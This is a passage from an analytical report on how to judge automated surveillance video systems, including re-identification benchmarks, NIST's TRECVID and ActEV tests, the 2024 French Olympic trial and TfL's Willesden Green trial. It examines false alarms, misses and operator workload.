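BRIAR's measures are closer to what an operator needs than Market-1501's. One sets each system to wrongly report a match for 1% of the people who aren't in the gallery, then measures the share of people in the gallery whom the system fails to identify. A 1% false match rate would still be too high for many uses. At an airport exit with 50,000 passengers a week, it would produce about 500 false matches a week.

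### Growing galleries and repeated handovers

Even if people never changed clothes, a search would get harder as more of them walked past the cameras. Zheng, Karanam and Radke (2018) object in *RPIfield* that re-ID tests use a fixed gallery, collected at the end of a video, whereas a real system may run for days while new candidates keep arriving. As the gallery grows, a correct image that ranks third at noon can fall to thirtieth by evening, even though the model hasn't changed.

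Bouma, Baan and colleagues (2013), in *Real-time tracking and fast retrieval of persons in multiple surveillance cameras*, measured how gallery size affected re-identification accuracy in a Dutch shopping mall. They started with 77 pairs of images and added images from another period until the gallery held 4,000. Accuracy at any fixed rank fell as the gallery grew, but it stayed about the same when they measured rank as a percentage of the gallery. A match among the top five of 100 images would typically be among the top 200 of 4,000.

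This gives a rough way to estimate workload. Suppose 50,000 people visit a station in 18 hours and each passes five cameras, producing 250,000 tracks. If the correct track is usually in the top 5%, an operator might have to look through 12,500 images. Limiting the search to half an hour leaves about 7,000 tracks if visitors arrive evenly, and the top 5% is then about 350 images. Removing cameras that the person couldn't have reached in time shortens the list further. Bouma's system compared colours, so the proportion may not hold exactly for a modern network, but a buyer can check this by repeating a search with a larger gallery.

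Market-1501 has an optional set of half a million extra distractors that makes the gallery about 32 times larger. *Faster Person Re-Identification* (2020) uses them to test both accuracy and speed. A paper that reports only the standard version leaves out the result that matters more for a large camera network.

Following someone live is harder still, because the risk of losing them grows with every handover. If each one succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is:

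0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

For all ten handovers to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 99% of the time. A system with a high score on single matches can therefore lose many suspects. An operator who checks each match can stop one mistake from directing the rest of the search at the wrong person.

### The installation at Cleveland's airport

Few academic groups have built a re-ID system for a working security site. *From the Lab to the Real World* (Camps, Gou and colleagues, 2017) describes one built for a busy airport. Besides a matching model, the system needed real-time detection and tracking, software that could share the work between computers without delay, and a screen designed for its users. The team also had to label video from the site before it could train and test the system. They report "very good performance" in real time.

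Slides on the same project, Camps and Sznaier's *Where does Video Analytics go next for TSA*, give figures for a simpler task, detecting people who walk the wrong way through an exit lane. If someone enters the secure area this way, staff may have to clear the terminal and screen everyone again. The team's alarm, installed at two exit lanes, made 628 detections over ten weeks of video, with no misses and 12 false alarms. At the time of the slides, the team was still working on following people across the airport, with test networks of five and seven cameras.

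The exit alarm's task was easier because it only involved tracking movement within a fixed area, not recognising the intruder on another camera, and almost everyone else was walking in the opposite direction. The alarm's low error rate is good evidence that automatic video analysis can work at an airport, but it does not show how often the re-ID software found the right person.

Press coverage blurred this distinction. Varton (2014) reported a 99.99% detection rate at an exit used by 50,000 people a week, with five false alarms a week, and then described the re-ID problem as solved. The solution was to photograph intruders from the front and both sides as they came in. That gives the software a better query, but it still has to find the same person in crowded footage from later cameras. On the benchmark that Karanam and colleagues built from the airport's video, even the best method they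 tested ranked the right person first less than half the time, which suggests how hard this was.

### Searching after the event

So far the benchmark has mostly overstated how ready these systems are for use. It can also understate it, because many police searches happen after an incident and someone checks the results. In 2010 a passenger hurried through security at Munich airport, and staff closed a terminal for hours because they couldn't trace the person in the recordings. Software could have helped without ranking the right image first, as long as one appeared near enough to the top for someone to notice.

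Bouma and colleagues tested this by having eight volunteers search for 17 people recorded in the Dutch mall. The volunteers had up to five minutes to find each person's other appearances on six cameras. Each volunteer searched for about half the people with a panel of similar-looking candidates and for the rest without it. They had the same map and synchronised video in both cases.

The volunteers missed 151 appearances without the panel and 95 with it, a reduction of 37%. All eight missed a smaller share with the panel. Even with the panel, they rarely picked the wrong person. The improvement came mainly from people who appeared more than four times, who also take the most work to trace by hand.

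The system compared little more than the colours of people's clothes at different heights, a method that modern networks easily beat on benchmarks. It was good enough to help, but the volunteers still missed 30% of appearances, so failing to find someone in such a search is weak evidence that the person was never there.

In a German project, Kolarow, Schenk and colleagues (2013, *APFel*) found that operators traced people in much less time with the project's system than by hand. They staged a theft at an airfield and a child getting lost at an airport, each recorded by four cameras, and asked trained operators to work out where the people involved had gone. Each operator used the system for one case and searched the other by hand.

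| Case | Video | With the system | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 40 minutes | 122 seconds | 533 seconds |
| Lost child | 80 minutes | 157 seconds | 632 seconds |

The system made the searches about four times faster. Its designers set a low threshold because an operator can dismiss a few wrong candidates but can't recover a match that the system never shows. The saving might be larger with more cameras, as the researchers expected, but each recording had only about 30 people, and a busy station would produce many more lookalikes.

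In live trials at another German airport, the operator always found the person and their full route within five minutes. The system had trouble when people stood close together, as they do at check-in, because the tracker couldn't track them separately and re-ID couldn't tell who was who until someone left the group.

*Finding suspects in multiple cameras for improved railway protection* (Marck, Bouma and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of the shopping-mall system at a small railway station in Poland, with its core technology unchanged. An actor left a bag among 50 students and boarded a train. The operator found who had left it, and the system picked the actor out again when the train returned. A search of earlier video also showed that the same person had inspected the station that morning. This was a single staged demonstration with a small crowd, so it shows that the equipment can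 be used at a new site but doesn't give an error rate.

More recent software can search much larger collections. Specker and colleagues searched 30,000 tracks from three real surveillance cameras for someone who appeared nine times, and their system put eight of those appearances at the top of its results. They chose this example to illustrate the system, so other searches may go worse. Still, the result is surprisingly good for a model that ranked the right person first less than half the time, on average, in tests on unfamiliar datasets. This may be partly because the system averages a person's appearance over a whole track, whereas the benchmark starts from single images.

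The results across datasets also look better from an investigator's point of view. After training on DukeMTMC, MGN's mAP on Market-1501 was only 37%, but it put a correct image in the top ten for 87% of queries. An investigator can use that match, which may show the person from a better angle, as a new query. A missed camera then leaves a gap in the route instead of ending the search. Searching again doesn't help if the model fails badly at a new site. After training on Market-1501, BoT found a correct image in the top ten for only 15% of queries on CUHK03.

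Police now buy software for this kind of search. Veritone Track, a US product, looks for people by features such as build, clothing and hair, without using the face. It grew out of Vision Semantics, which researchers at Queen Mary University of London spun off in 2007 and Veritone bought in 2022. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Track had about 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Veritone hasn't published accuracy figures for it, such as how many people the software misses or how often it leads police to the wrong person.

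A buyer can run a trial to measure what share of a person's appearances investigators find with and without the software, how long they take, and how often they pick a stranger when the person was never there. Twenty employees walk known routes through the site on a busy day, and half of them take off or change a coat on the way. One group of investigators then uses the software to search for all 20, and for ten other people who never entered. A second group does the same searches by hand.

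## Government tests on hidden surveillance video

Most of the scores discussed so far come from video that developers could download. Even when organisers withhold the correct answers, as MOTChallenge does, a team can watch the test videos, see where its software fails and adjust it. In a sequestered test, teams hand over finished software and the organisers run it on video that the developers have never seen. The next step in judging a score is to look for such a test, preferably on long recordings in which little happens, because that is what most surveillance cameras record.

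NIST, the US standards institute, has tested software on surveillance video since 2008, but it hid the video for only part of that time.

| Test | Footage | Could teams get the test video? | Who ran the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRECVID airport task, 2008–2017 | Passengers at Gatwick | Yes | The teams |
| ActEV sequestered leaderboard, 2019–2021 | Actors at a training site | No | NIST |
| ActEV self-reported leaderboard, from 2021 | Actors at the same site | Yes | The teams |

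Godil and colleagues point out that competitions with downloadable test sets rely on trust, because teams can inspect the video. Because NIST ran the software itself, it could also measure processing time. If a system took longer to process a video than the video lasted, NIST rescored it as though it had stopped when that time ran out.

### Ten years of airport video

The first of these tests used footage from the UK Home Office, which had built a library of surveillance video called i-LIDS (Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems) for testing detection software. For TRECVID, NIST's annual evaluation of video analysis, the Home Office recorded about 100 hours of video at Gatwick Airport, using five cameras on ten days. Teams trained on half of the footage and searched the other half for ten kinds of event, such as running, hugging, pointing and putting something down.

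Earlier tests had used datasets about a hundred times smaller. *The TRECVid 2008 Event Detection Evaluation*, by Rose, Fiscus and colleagues, says such limited tests had resulted in "significantly overstating performance".

NIST scored each system by a cost that combines misses and false alarms:

cost = miss rate + 0.005 × false alarms per hour of video from one camera

A perfect system scores 0, and one that never reports anything scores 1. Twenty false alarms an hour add as much to the score as missing one event in ten. A system with no misses and 100 false alarms an hour would get a respectable-looking 0.5, despite raising 2,400 false alarms per camera per day.

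In 2008 the best systems did well on only two of the ten events. The lowest error scores were 0.0003 for a person who waits at a lift and doesn't get in, and 0.354 for someone walking the wrong way through a controlled door. Each of these events could happen in only one place in the picture, where people appeared large. For the other eight events, the lowest scores ranged from 0.851 to 1.0, little or no better than the 1.0 that software would score by doing nothing.

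The lift result is based on very few cases. *Event Detection in Airport Surveillance*, by Ajot, Fiscus and colleagues, gives the event's frequency as 0.11 an hour, or about six cases in 50 hours. NIST's rule of thumb is that a test needs at least 30 errors before the measured error rate is likely to be within 30% of the true one.

Still, the order of difficulty was a good guide to which task to try first. The wrong-way alarm at Cleveland's airport, which missed nobody in ten weeks of video, did much the same job as the second-easiest task at Gatwick. The best score of 0.354 understated what developers could achieve once they fitted an alarm to a particular exit.

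By 2016, teams were using deep networks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *BUPT-MCPRL at TRECVID 2016*, reported better results than the other entrants on about ten hours of Gatwick video.

| Event | Lowest cost, 2008 | Cost, 2016 | Found, 2016 | Missed, 2016 | False alarms, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.85 | 0.66 | 22 | 41 | 11 |
| Hugging | 0.99 | 0.66 | 60 | 113 | 18 |
| Group splitting up | 0.97 | 0.83 | 36 | 140 | 75 |
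| People meeting | 1.00 | 0.88 | 58 | 265 | 114 |
| Pointing | 1.00 | 0.93 | 156 | 773 | 207 |
| Putting down an object | 1.00 | 0.96 | 21 | 327 | 54 |

This was real progress, but the system still missed about two-thirds of the people running and 94% of the objects put down. Over roughly the same years, pedestrian detectors improved much more on the Caltech benchmark. Anyone judging by that benchmark alone would have greatly overestimated how well software could recognise what pedestrians were doing.

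Eleven false alarms for running in ten hours is about 26 per camera per day, or 2,600 a day for an installation with 100 cameras. The rate without human help may be higher, because Zhao and colleagues label the results as automatic in one place and interactive in another. In the interactive version, a person spent up to 25 minutes removing wrong detections. Fiscus and Michel (2013), in *2013 TRECVID Workshop*, report that this filtering lowered the average cost score by 1% to 84% for six of the seven teams that tried both versions.

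Finding more events could mean raising many more false alarms. *2015 TRECVID Workshop* (Michel, 2015) gives counts for several systems that looked for hugs in 2014 and 2015. One found 36 hugs with 90 false alarms, while another found 61 with 3,022 false alarms, a precision of 2%.

The test video also changed between rounds, so the scores for 2008 and 2016 aren't strictly comparable. From 2015, NIST left out one of the five cameras because it recorded few events of interest. This saved effort but removed some of the uneventful video that would make up most of what an installed system processes.

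The answer key was also imperfect. Ajot and colleagues found that individual annotators missed many events, so some apparent false alarms could have been correct. In 2008, NIST had people review the most likely cases, which added 185 events, or 2.5%, far too few to explain the poor scores.

### How to read the ActEV score

In 2018 NIST began a successor called ActEV (Activities in Extended Video) for DIVA, a video analysis programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *Activities in Extended Videos Evaluation* (NIST, 2019) gives ActEV's purposes as searching recorded video and raising alarms in real time. The first round covered 12 activities, and the 2020 round, ActEV'20, covered 37. In the 2020 round, NIST ran the teams' software on 140 hours of hidden video from indoor and outdoor cameras, recorded by day and night.

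The main score combines two quantities, measured separately for each activity. One is the miss rate. The other is the time-based false alarm rate, which divides the total duration of false detections by the amount of video in which the activity doesn't occur. Researchers plot the miss rate against the false alarm rate at different operating thresholds and average it over false alarm rates from 0 to 0.2:

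nAUDC = (1 / 0.2) × area under the miss-rate curve from 0 to 0.2

The abbreviation stands for normalised area under the detection error tradeoff curve. A score of 0 is perfect, and a system that detects nothing scores 100%.

The upper limit of 0.2 is very generous. For each activity, it allows 12 minutes of false alarms per hour of video in which the activity does not occur. An operator searching 100 cameras for a single activity at that setting would have false alarms on about 20 of them at any moment. Searching for all 37 activities could produce over seven hours of false alarms per hour of video, because alarms for different activities can overlap.

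The number of alarms depends on how long each one lasted, which the score does not include. If each lasted ten seconds, 12 minutes of alarms per hour would mean 72 alarms an hour, or 1,728 per camera per day. If each lasted a minute, there would be 288 per camera per day.

Ten teams submitted 40 systems between them. The table gives each team's best result. A processing time of 1 means the software took as long as the video lasted.

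| Team | nAUDC | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| University of Central Florida (UCF) | 37% | 0.68 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 39% | 0.50 |
| OPPO Research Institute | 41% | 1.34 |
| University of Maryland and UCF | 42% | 1.25 |
| University of Maryland | 47% | 0.68 |
| IBM, MIT and Purdue | 51% | 0.37 |
| IBM | 53% | 1.00 |
| City University of Hong Kong | 54% | 0.15 |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 62% | 0.97 |
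| Johns Hopkins University | 63% | 4.52 |

UCF's system therefore missed an average of 37% of activities across settings that ranged from no false alarms to 12 minutes of false alarms an hour. An operator would need a setting near the strict end of that range, where the miss rate is higher than the average. To see how much higher, a buyer would need the full curve of miss rates against false alarm rates. NIST's leaderboard also listed the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.04, or 2.4 minutes an hour. That figure is more useful, but 2.4 minutes an hour is still a lot of false alarms.

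Processing times would change which systems a buyer considered. OPPO's system came third but needed about 80 minutes to process an hour of video, so on that hardware it would have fallen steadily behind a live camera. Carnegie Mellon's system scored two points better and processed an hour of video in half an hour.

### Which activities were hardest

Averaged over all ten teams, the scores differed far more between activities than between the leading teams.

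| Activity | Average nAUDC |
|---|---|
| Person rides a bicycle | 25% |
| Vehicle makes a U-turn | 26% |
| Person sits down | 43% |
| Person puts down an object | 49% |
| Person picks up an object | 52% |
| Person closes a building door | 66% |
| Person abandons a package | 84% |
| Person steals an object | 84% |

The last two were by far the hardest, and they are the only two of the 37 activities that Corona and colleagues mark as threats. An average over all activities therefore hides the results that security staff care about most, so a railway could not have used UCF's 37% to judge whether the software would find an abandoned bag.

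Putting down an object was much easier to detect than abandoning one, perhaps because the software has to connect an abandoned object with its owner and recognise that the owner then left. A U-turn, by contrast, is complete in a few seconds and looks much the same every time. Rare activities also give software less to learn from, and some had as few as five examples in the public training data.

The order of difficulty is probably a better predictor of field performance than the scores themselves. Error rates depend on the threshold, the site and the lighting, but linking several events over time is likely to remain harder than detecting one distinctive movement. This is consistent with the trouble that French operators had with abandoned objects.

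### Hidden video from a familiar site

Keeping the test video secret prevents developers from tuning their software to it, but they may still know the site. The ActEV'20 test video came from what NIST called the "known facility". Teams had a map and a 3D model of the grounds, and could train on 27 hours of labelled video from the same place, some of it from cameras also used in the test. ActEV'20 therefore most closely resembled the situation of an operator who has labelled dozens of hours of its own video and given it to the vendor.

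ActEV's stated aim was software that works in both known and unknown facilities, and the difference in performance between the two would be the most useful figure for a buyer. The main results of 2020 and 2022 don't include that figure, because both come from the known facility. *TRECVID22 Activity Detection in Extended Video Task Summary* (Fiscus, Lee and colleagues, 2022) still lists video from a new site, along with new camera views, among the challenges for future rounds. Re-ID models did much worse at new sites, but that doesn't show how much worse activity detectors would do.

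NIST also stopped hiding the test video in later rounds. In a version it opened in 2021, teams download the video, run their software on their own computers and upload the output. The *Call for Participation* (2021) described this as "lowering the entry bar for new participants". NIST reduced the test to 16 hours of video and 20 activities, which do not include abandoning a package or stealing an object. The average score therefore covers an easier selection of activities.

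It also uses a stricter and clearer measure, the miss rate at 0.1 false alarms per minute. In December 2022 the best system, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, missed 58% of activities when it had to identify only when they happened, and 63% when it also had to mark where. The University of Maryland's system missed 78% and 81%. The other four teams' systems missed at least 96%.

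The 2022 measure is stricter than the 2020 score, so these worse figures don't show that the software deteriorated. The 2020 score covered rates of up to 72 false alarms an hour, assuming ten-second alarms, while the 2022 measure allows six. Six an hour is still 144 a day per camera for each activity. If 100 cameras were looking for one activity that happened once a day, they would raise 14,400 false alarms a day and, at a miss rate of 58%, would still miss the real event more often than not.

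NIST used the same 16 hours of video for at least the fifth time in its 2024 round. The rules forbid teams to look at the test video, but NIST has to trust them to comply. Each team may also submit up to 50 results, and a team that tries dozens of variations and keeps the best will tend to fit its software to those 16 hours, even if nobody watches them. The 2022 scores are also too old to show what the models of 2026 can do. A buyer therefore needs a new test, which can use unreleased video from the operator's own cameras, with each vendor installing finished software on a computer that the operator controls.

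### Real passengers and professional actors

The hidden ActEV video came from MEVA, a dataset that Corona and colleagues filmed with actors in Indiana. To make the video realistic, they turned a foyer into a working café, ran buses to a timetable and filmed in both snow and extreme heat. Squads of five to eight actors received cards with times, places and activities, and each squad's leader assigned the roles. When the researchers had tried giving individual actors detailed instructions, the actors focused on completing their lists and behaved less naturally.

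The crew also filmed periods without any script. Common activities such as opening doors happened on their own, but the researchers had to script thefts and abandoned packages to get enough of them. An actor told to steal may behave differently from a thief trying not to be noticed, so real thefts could be harder to detect. Access controls at the site also kept out most people who weren't taking part. False alarm rates could be higher at a crowded station, where far more people would be doing things that resemble the target activity.

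The Gatwick footage showed real passengers, but NIST scored only actions they happened to take during the recording, and none of these was theft or leaving a bag behind. Neither test measured how often software misses thefts or abandoned bags among ordinary passengers.

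## Automatic alarms in the field: the Paris Olympics and the London Underground

In a field trial, unlike in NIST's tests, staff are there to respond to the alarms, and the software runs on the operator's own cameras, with uncontrolled crowds and weather. A trial is therefore the most direct evidence of readiness, but its results are harder to interpret than a benchmark's. Usually nobody has labelled the video, each operator decides what counts as a correct alarm, and staff can change a threshold or switch off an event type halfway through. The sixth step in judging a system is to work out what each figure from a trial counts. Two public bodies have released enough detail to do this: the committee that assessed the French experiment of 2024, and Transport for London (TfL), which tried automatic alarms at Willesden Green Underground station in 2022 and 2023.

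### What the French operators tested

The French rules allowed software to look for eight kinds of event. Four operators took part: the Paris police, the railway SNCF, the metro operator RATP and the city of Cannes. The Comité d'évaluation judged performance separately for each kind of event.

| Event | Tested by | Committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into a forbidden zone | All four | Broadly satisfactory |
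| Movement in the wrong direction | Police, Cannes | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd density | All four | Broadly satisfactory |
| Sudden crowd movement | All four | Uncertain, very few alarms |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, RATP, Cannes | Uneven |
| Weapon | Cannes | Uneven |
| Fire | Police, Cannes | Very unsatisfactory |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Police, Cannes | Very unsatisfactory |

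The three Paris operators used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a product from Videtics. ChapsVision also won a contract, but nobody used its software. At its largest, the experiment covered about 800 cameras in some 70 places. The law banned face recognition and other biometric identification, and neither product learned from the video it analysed on site.

### Correct alarms and useful alarms

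RATP published the most complete counts. For the Olympics, it recorded how many alarms were technically correct, how many were false, and how many were operationally relevant, meaning that its operators passed them on to the security control room.

| Event | Correct | False | Precision | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
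| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| All three | 1,569 | 516 | 75% | 14 |

Only about one alarm in 150 was worth passing on, although a vendor could truthfully advertise a precision of 75%. More accurate detection would hardly have changed this. Even with no false alarms, RATP's operators would have looked at 1,569 correct alarms to find 14 useful ones, or one in 112. Most of the unnecessary work came from correct alarms, such as those for staff who were allowed to be in the tunnels, which a more accurate detector would still raise. A list of planned maintenance work might help remove them.

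One maintenance worker who stays in a forbidden zone can set off several correct alarms, so the number of correct alarms can exceed the number of intruders. To limit these repeats, Wintics set a minimum gap between alarms of the same type from the same zone. On RATP's system, the gap was eventually 30 seconds because the network was so busy. A longer gap would have reduced the number of alarms, but a second person might have entered unnoticed during it.

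SNCF had similar trouble with abandoned objects. Of its 270 alarms for them during the Olympics, 168 were false. The software mistook station furniture for luggage in 94 of these, and reacted to things like reflections, puddles and patches of light in another 35. Of the 102 correct alarms, 81 were for cleaning equipment. SNCF considered the other 21 relevant, or 8% of the 270.

That 8% isn't directly comparable with RATP's 1% for the same event, because the two operators meant different things by "relevant". SNCF counted an object as potentially relevant if its contents were hidden, as with a suitcase or an opaque bin bag, or if it was dangerous in itself, like a gas cylinder. It didn't count objects such as buckets or brooms. None of SNCF's 21 relevant alarms led to an intervention during the Olympics.

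Whether an alarm is correct also depends on the definition of "correct". If a suitcase stands alone in the picture for a minute while its owner waits just outside the frame, it isn't abandoned. But software that raises an alarm has done what its designers intended, and an operator might be glad to check. One operator could count the alarm as a success and another as a false alarm.

Accounts of the interventions also differ. RATP wrote that 62 operational interventions were based directly on an alarm. According to the Comité d'évaluation, operators referred these 62 cases to the control room for further checks, and only a few led to staff going to the scene. The Paris police reported that 55 alarms during the Paralympics allowed the command room to take action, but the committee found only one police intervention in the whole experiment that depended on the software.

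One headline figure is simply wrong. The committee's report puts SNCF's Olympic alarms at 989, more than 80% of them correct. By event, there were 714 for intrusion, 270 for abandoned objects and five for crowd density. The correct ones included 102 for objects and all five for density. For intrusion, SNCF counted 660 correct alarms and 233 false ones across all its events, so no more than 660 of the correct ones can have come from the Olympics:

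highest possible precision = (660 + 102 + 5) / 989 = 78%

The Olympic figure could be at most 78%, and only if every intrusion alarm outside the Olympics were false. If those alarms were all correct, the Olympic figure would be 59%. If SNCF's average precision for intrusion, 74%, also held during the Olympics, the Olympic figure would be about 64%. Readers can't check this from the headline percentage alone, which is a good reason to ask for the counts.

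### Alarms per camera per day

Alarms per camera per day give a comparable measure of workload. RATP analysed up to 300 video streams at a time for 20 days, moving the software between 830 cameras to follow the events. Cannes ran 17 cameras for the 13 days of its film festival.

| Trial | Alarms | Camera-days | Alarms per camera per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 6,000 | 0.35 |
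| Cannes, film festival | 37,194 | 221 | 168 |

Each camera in Cannes produced nearly 500 times as many alarms as one in the metro. RATP had about 104 alarms a day in total, which would take less than an hour to check at 30 seconds each. Cannes had about 2,860 a day, or one every 30 seconds around the clock. Checking them at the same speed would have taken up the entire shift of the one municipal police officer on duty, and the officers also had to keep a log by hand. They dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, about 69%, and none of these required anyone to go to the scene.

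Videtics' software was not necessarily 500 times worse than Wintics', because the two were tested under different conditions. The festival took place largely outdoors, in dense crowds, and Cannes tested event types that RATP never tried. Cannes also had only four days for calibration, when technicians draw the zones and set the thresholds, while RATP had ten before the Olympics.

Benchmarks also test systems at settings far from those that operators use. RATP's 516 false alarms come to 0.09 per camera per day, or about one every 12 days. NIST's 2022 test measured misses at a rate of 144 false alarms per camera per day for each activity, more than 1,600 times as many. RATP would not have accepted that rate, and the systems NIST tested would miss more at a threshold strict enough for the metro.

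### Where the false alarms came from

Camera position mattered most for some tasks. The Comité d'évaluation describes results as excellent when the software used a low camera in good light to detect people entering a zone, and errors as especially common when it used a very high camera to detect abandoned objects. Operators often mount street cameras high up to protect them from theft and damage, which makes the picture less precise. A camera too close to a packed crowd doesn't capture whole bodies, and the software then has trouble counting people. Results were generally better in station corridors than in open spaces, partly because of the cameras' positions.

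Weather and light caused other errors. When it rained, the software mistook puddles at the Gare du Nord for luggage. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue, it mistook branches moving in the wind, animals and insects for intruders. It worked much worse at night, even with infrared. Car headlights, flashing beacons, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise set off the fire alarms.

Perspective also caused errors. SNCF's system at first had difficulty distinguishing the edge of a train from the track, so passengers getting on and off set off intrusion alarms. Technicians can shrink the detection zone to avoid such errors, but if they make it too small, the system will miss people who are in danger, such as someone sitting on the edge of a platform, who appears partly on the platform and partly on the track.

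Some errors came from wrong or outdated calibration. Organisers added furniture to the Gare du Nord after the technicians had finished calibrating, and the software reported it as abandoned. During the Nice–Cannes marathon, the software had the permitted direction of travel reversed, and nobody fixed it before the race ended. At a music awards ceremony in Cannes, some alarm zones were in the wrong places because of poor coordination with the organisers. A knock to a camera can also shift a zone to a different part of the scene.

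These causes need different remedies. Retraining might enable the software to recognise a puddle, but it won't help if a camera is too high or a technician doesn't know where the organisers will put the barriers. Before paying for a better model, a buyer should therefore ask the vendor to sort a sample of false alarms by cause, as SNCF did with its 168.

### What the alarm counts leave out

The French counts contain almost no information about misses, but SNCF did compare its incident reports with the cameras and periods in the trial. It found no reported event that the software should have caught. This is mildly reassuring, but incident reports include only what staff noticed. The comparison also showed that the system missed dangerous crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July because none of the cameras set up for crowd density had a view of it.

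The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or entering a forbidden zone, and check whether an alarm followed. This would have taken little effort for most event types. Without such tests, the 79% precision for intrusion on the metro is consistent with a system that catches nearly every intruder or one that misses half of them.

Alarm thresholds hid further misses, because several operators deliberately set them so that few alarms would reach their staff. For crowd density, a typical setting required more than ten people at over five per square metre, and Cannes recorded no density alarms during its festival. SNCF reported 100% precision for density at the Olympics, based on five alarms. A system whose alarms are right only 60% of the time would get five out of five right about once in 13 attempts, so this result is weak evidence of high precision,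 and it does not measure recall.

Operators also dropped the alarms that worked worst. During setup, the Paris police found that the software confused people lying on the ground with any object of similar size, so they never used that alarm. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a fallen person. An average over the alarms that remain in a trial will look better than one over everything the operator hoped to detect.

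Heavy policing had the opposite effect, making the software look less useful than it might be in an ordinary week. The Games had so many police, stewards and volunteers that they usually saw trouble first. At one stadium, a camera watched a side entrance where police officers were already checking everyone. RATP gave the heavy staffing as one reason so few correct alarms reached its control room. SNCF expects the same system to lead to far more interventions in normal times, which is plausible but has not been measured.

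When SNCF chose its stations, it left out those near the Stade de France, which had plenty of staff, and those where nobody could arrive in time to act on an alarm. The software is most useful between these extremes, where staff can't watch everything but can respond quickly. At Vaires-sur-Marne, for example, the police used it to watch a large uninhabited area across the river from the competition, with drones and bicycle patrols ready to check an alarm.

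### How Cannes improved without on-site learning

After the festival, Cannes ran more trials at the music awards, the marathon and its Christmas market. Officers who had called the first system discouraging were satisfied with the later one, although it still made many errors. Because the software didn't learn from the cameras, their greater satisfaction must be due mostly to how people used it.

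The city chose its cameras more carefully, preferring fixed ones that were not too high and had a suitable resolution, and it raised the threshold for alarms. Videtics adjusted the settings with the police and provided an on-call technician, and the national police appointed an officer who knew the area to supervise the work. Unlike the marathon, the Christmas market also lasted long enough for technicians to correct their mistakes.

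The work also became easier. An electronic log replaced the handwritten one, and extra screens let officers do other tasks while they waited for alarms. At the market they had to cover only nine hours a day instead of 24. Some of the officers' greater satisfaction may therefore have had little to do with accuracy.

Weapon detection improved more clearly between the festival and the Christmas market. At the festival, the software reacted to outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, but missed some of the guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. At the Christmas market, it spotted the rifles of soldiers on patrol. It also detected a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall, and municipal police went to check. No other alarm in any of the Cannes trials sent officers to the scene. The software still confused weapons with bag straps and pushchairs.

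The Comité d'évaluation attributes the improvement in Cannes to lower cameras, better settings and smoother work with the supplier. A better model may also have helped, because suppliers could retrain their models elsewhere and install an update, as Wintics partly did before the Olympics. The committee gives no alarm count for the later events, so the fall in workload can't be calculated. Raising the threshold must have removed some correct alarms along with the false ones, and nobody measured how many. Even so, a first trial with four days of calibration understated what the same type of system could do after six months of adjustment.

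### Why the users wanted to keep it

Almost all the RATP and SNCF staff who spoke to the committee wanted to keep the system. In an internal survey at SNCF, five of six video operators favoured further trials. One said that the false alarms weren't a nuisance because the reason for them was always clear. All the SNCF staff involved had volunteered, which probably made them more favourable than average. Police officers were more reserved, and one told the committee that the technology was perhaps the future but not the present.

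This approval is understandable despite the low share of useful alarms. SNCF received 1,552 alarms over 56 days, or about 28 a day, which its existing staff could handle. The system also occasionally found something serious. At the Gare du Nord, an alarm led an operator to someone on the Eurostar tracks who was willing to crawl under a locomotive. SNCF said an accident there could have disrupted trains to London for hours during the Games.

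Abandoned luggage is also disruptive enough to justify some false alarms. SNCF sets up a security perimeter around about 14,000 objects a year. Staff have 20 minutes to investigate a bag once they find it, and an early alarm improves their chances of finding the owner still in the station. RATP, where the number of abandoned objects rose by 263% between 2019 and 2023, considers these alarms extremely valuable, despite a precision of 22%.

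The committee concluded that the software's operational value was "limited but real". SNCF made seven interventions because of the software, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. Its share of the software contract cost about €238,000, or €34,000 per intervention, though some of that paid for setup. *Bilan de la mise en œuvre de la loi du 19 mai* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a French Senate report, argues that interventions can't be the only measure, because an alarm also helps when an operator checks the picture and finds nothing wrong. It considers the results too patchy to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, and recommends extending the experiment.

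### A year at Willesden Green

TfL's trial differed from the French one in that it lasted a full year at a single station and the developers could retrain the models on video from that station. TfL's internal report, *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, which TfL released with parts blacked out, reports that the system used analogue cameras about 20 years old. One technical passage gives their number as 24.

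The system produced over 44,000 alerts between October 2022 and September 2023. About 19,000 went to station supervisors, an average of 55 a day according to TfL. That is roughly two per camera per day, or six times RATP's rate. Most of the other alerts were for fare evasion, which TfL recorded without notifying station staff because it was concerned about violence against them.

| Alert | Number |
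|---|---|
| Fare evasion | over 26,000 |
| Unauthorised access | over 7,000 |
| Person over the yellow line for 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Person on a bench for ten minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bike or e-scooter | 644 |
| Passenger unable to get through the station | 127 |
| Unattended item | 76 |
| Arms raised | 66 |
| Wheelchair | 59 |
| Weapon | 6 |

These figures include staged tests, which affect the smallest categories most. A police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun through the station while it was closed, and nobody reported a real weapon there during the trial. All six weapon alerts may therefore have come from the tests.

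Many of the unwanted alerts were technically correct, as in Paris. Train drivers set off the unauthorised-access alert whenever they walked past the end of the platform after emptying a train, until TfL removed one gate from the system. The litter detector accurately found newspapers and paper cups, but its alerts annoyed staff so much that TfL switched it off. Night supervisors asked for every alert except the person-on-track one to be turned off during closing hours.

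Other alerts were wrong because the software couldn't tell e-scooters from children's scooters, or unfolded folding bikes from ordinary ones, and TfL eventually gave up on both. It also reported children following a parent through the ticket gate as fare evaders, most often when schools opened and closed. TfL fixed this by having the software ignore anyone shorter than the gate. Direct sunlight and shadows on the benches also caused errors.

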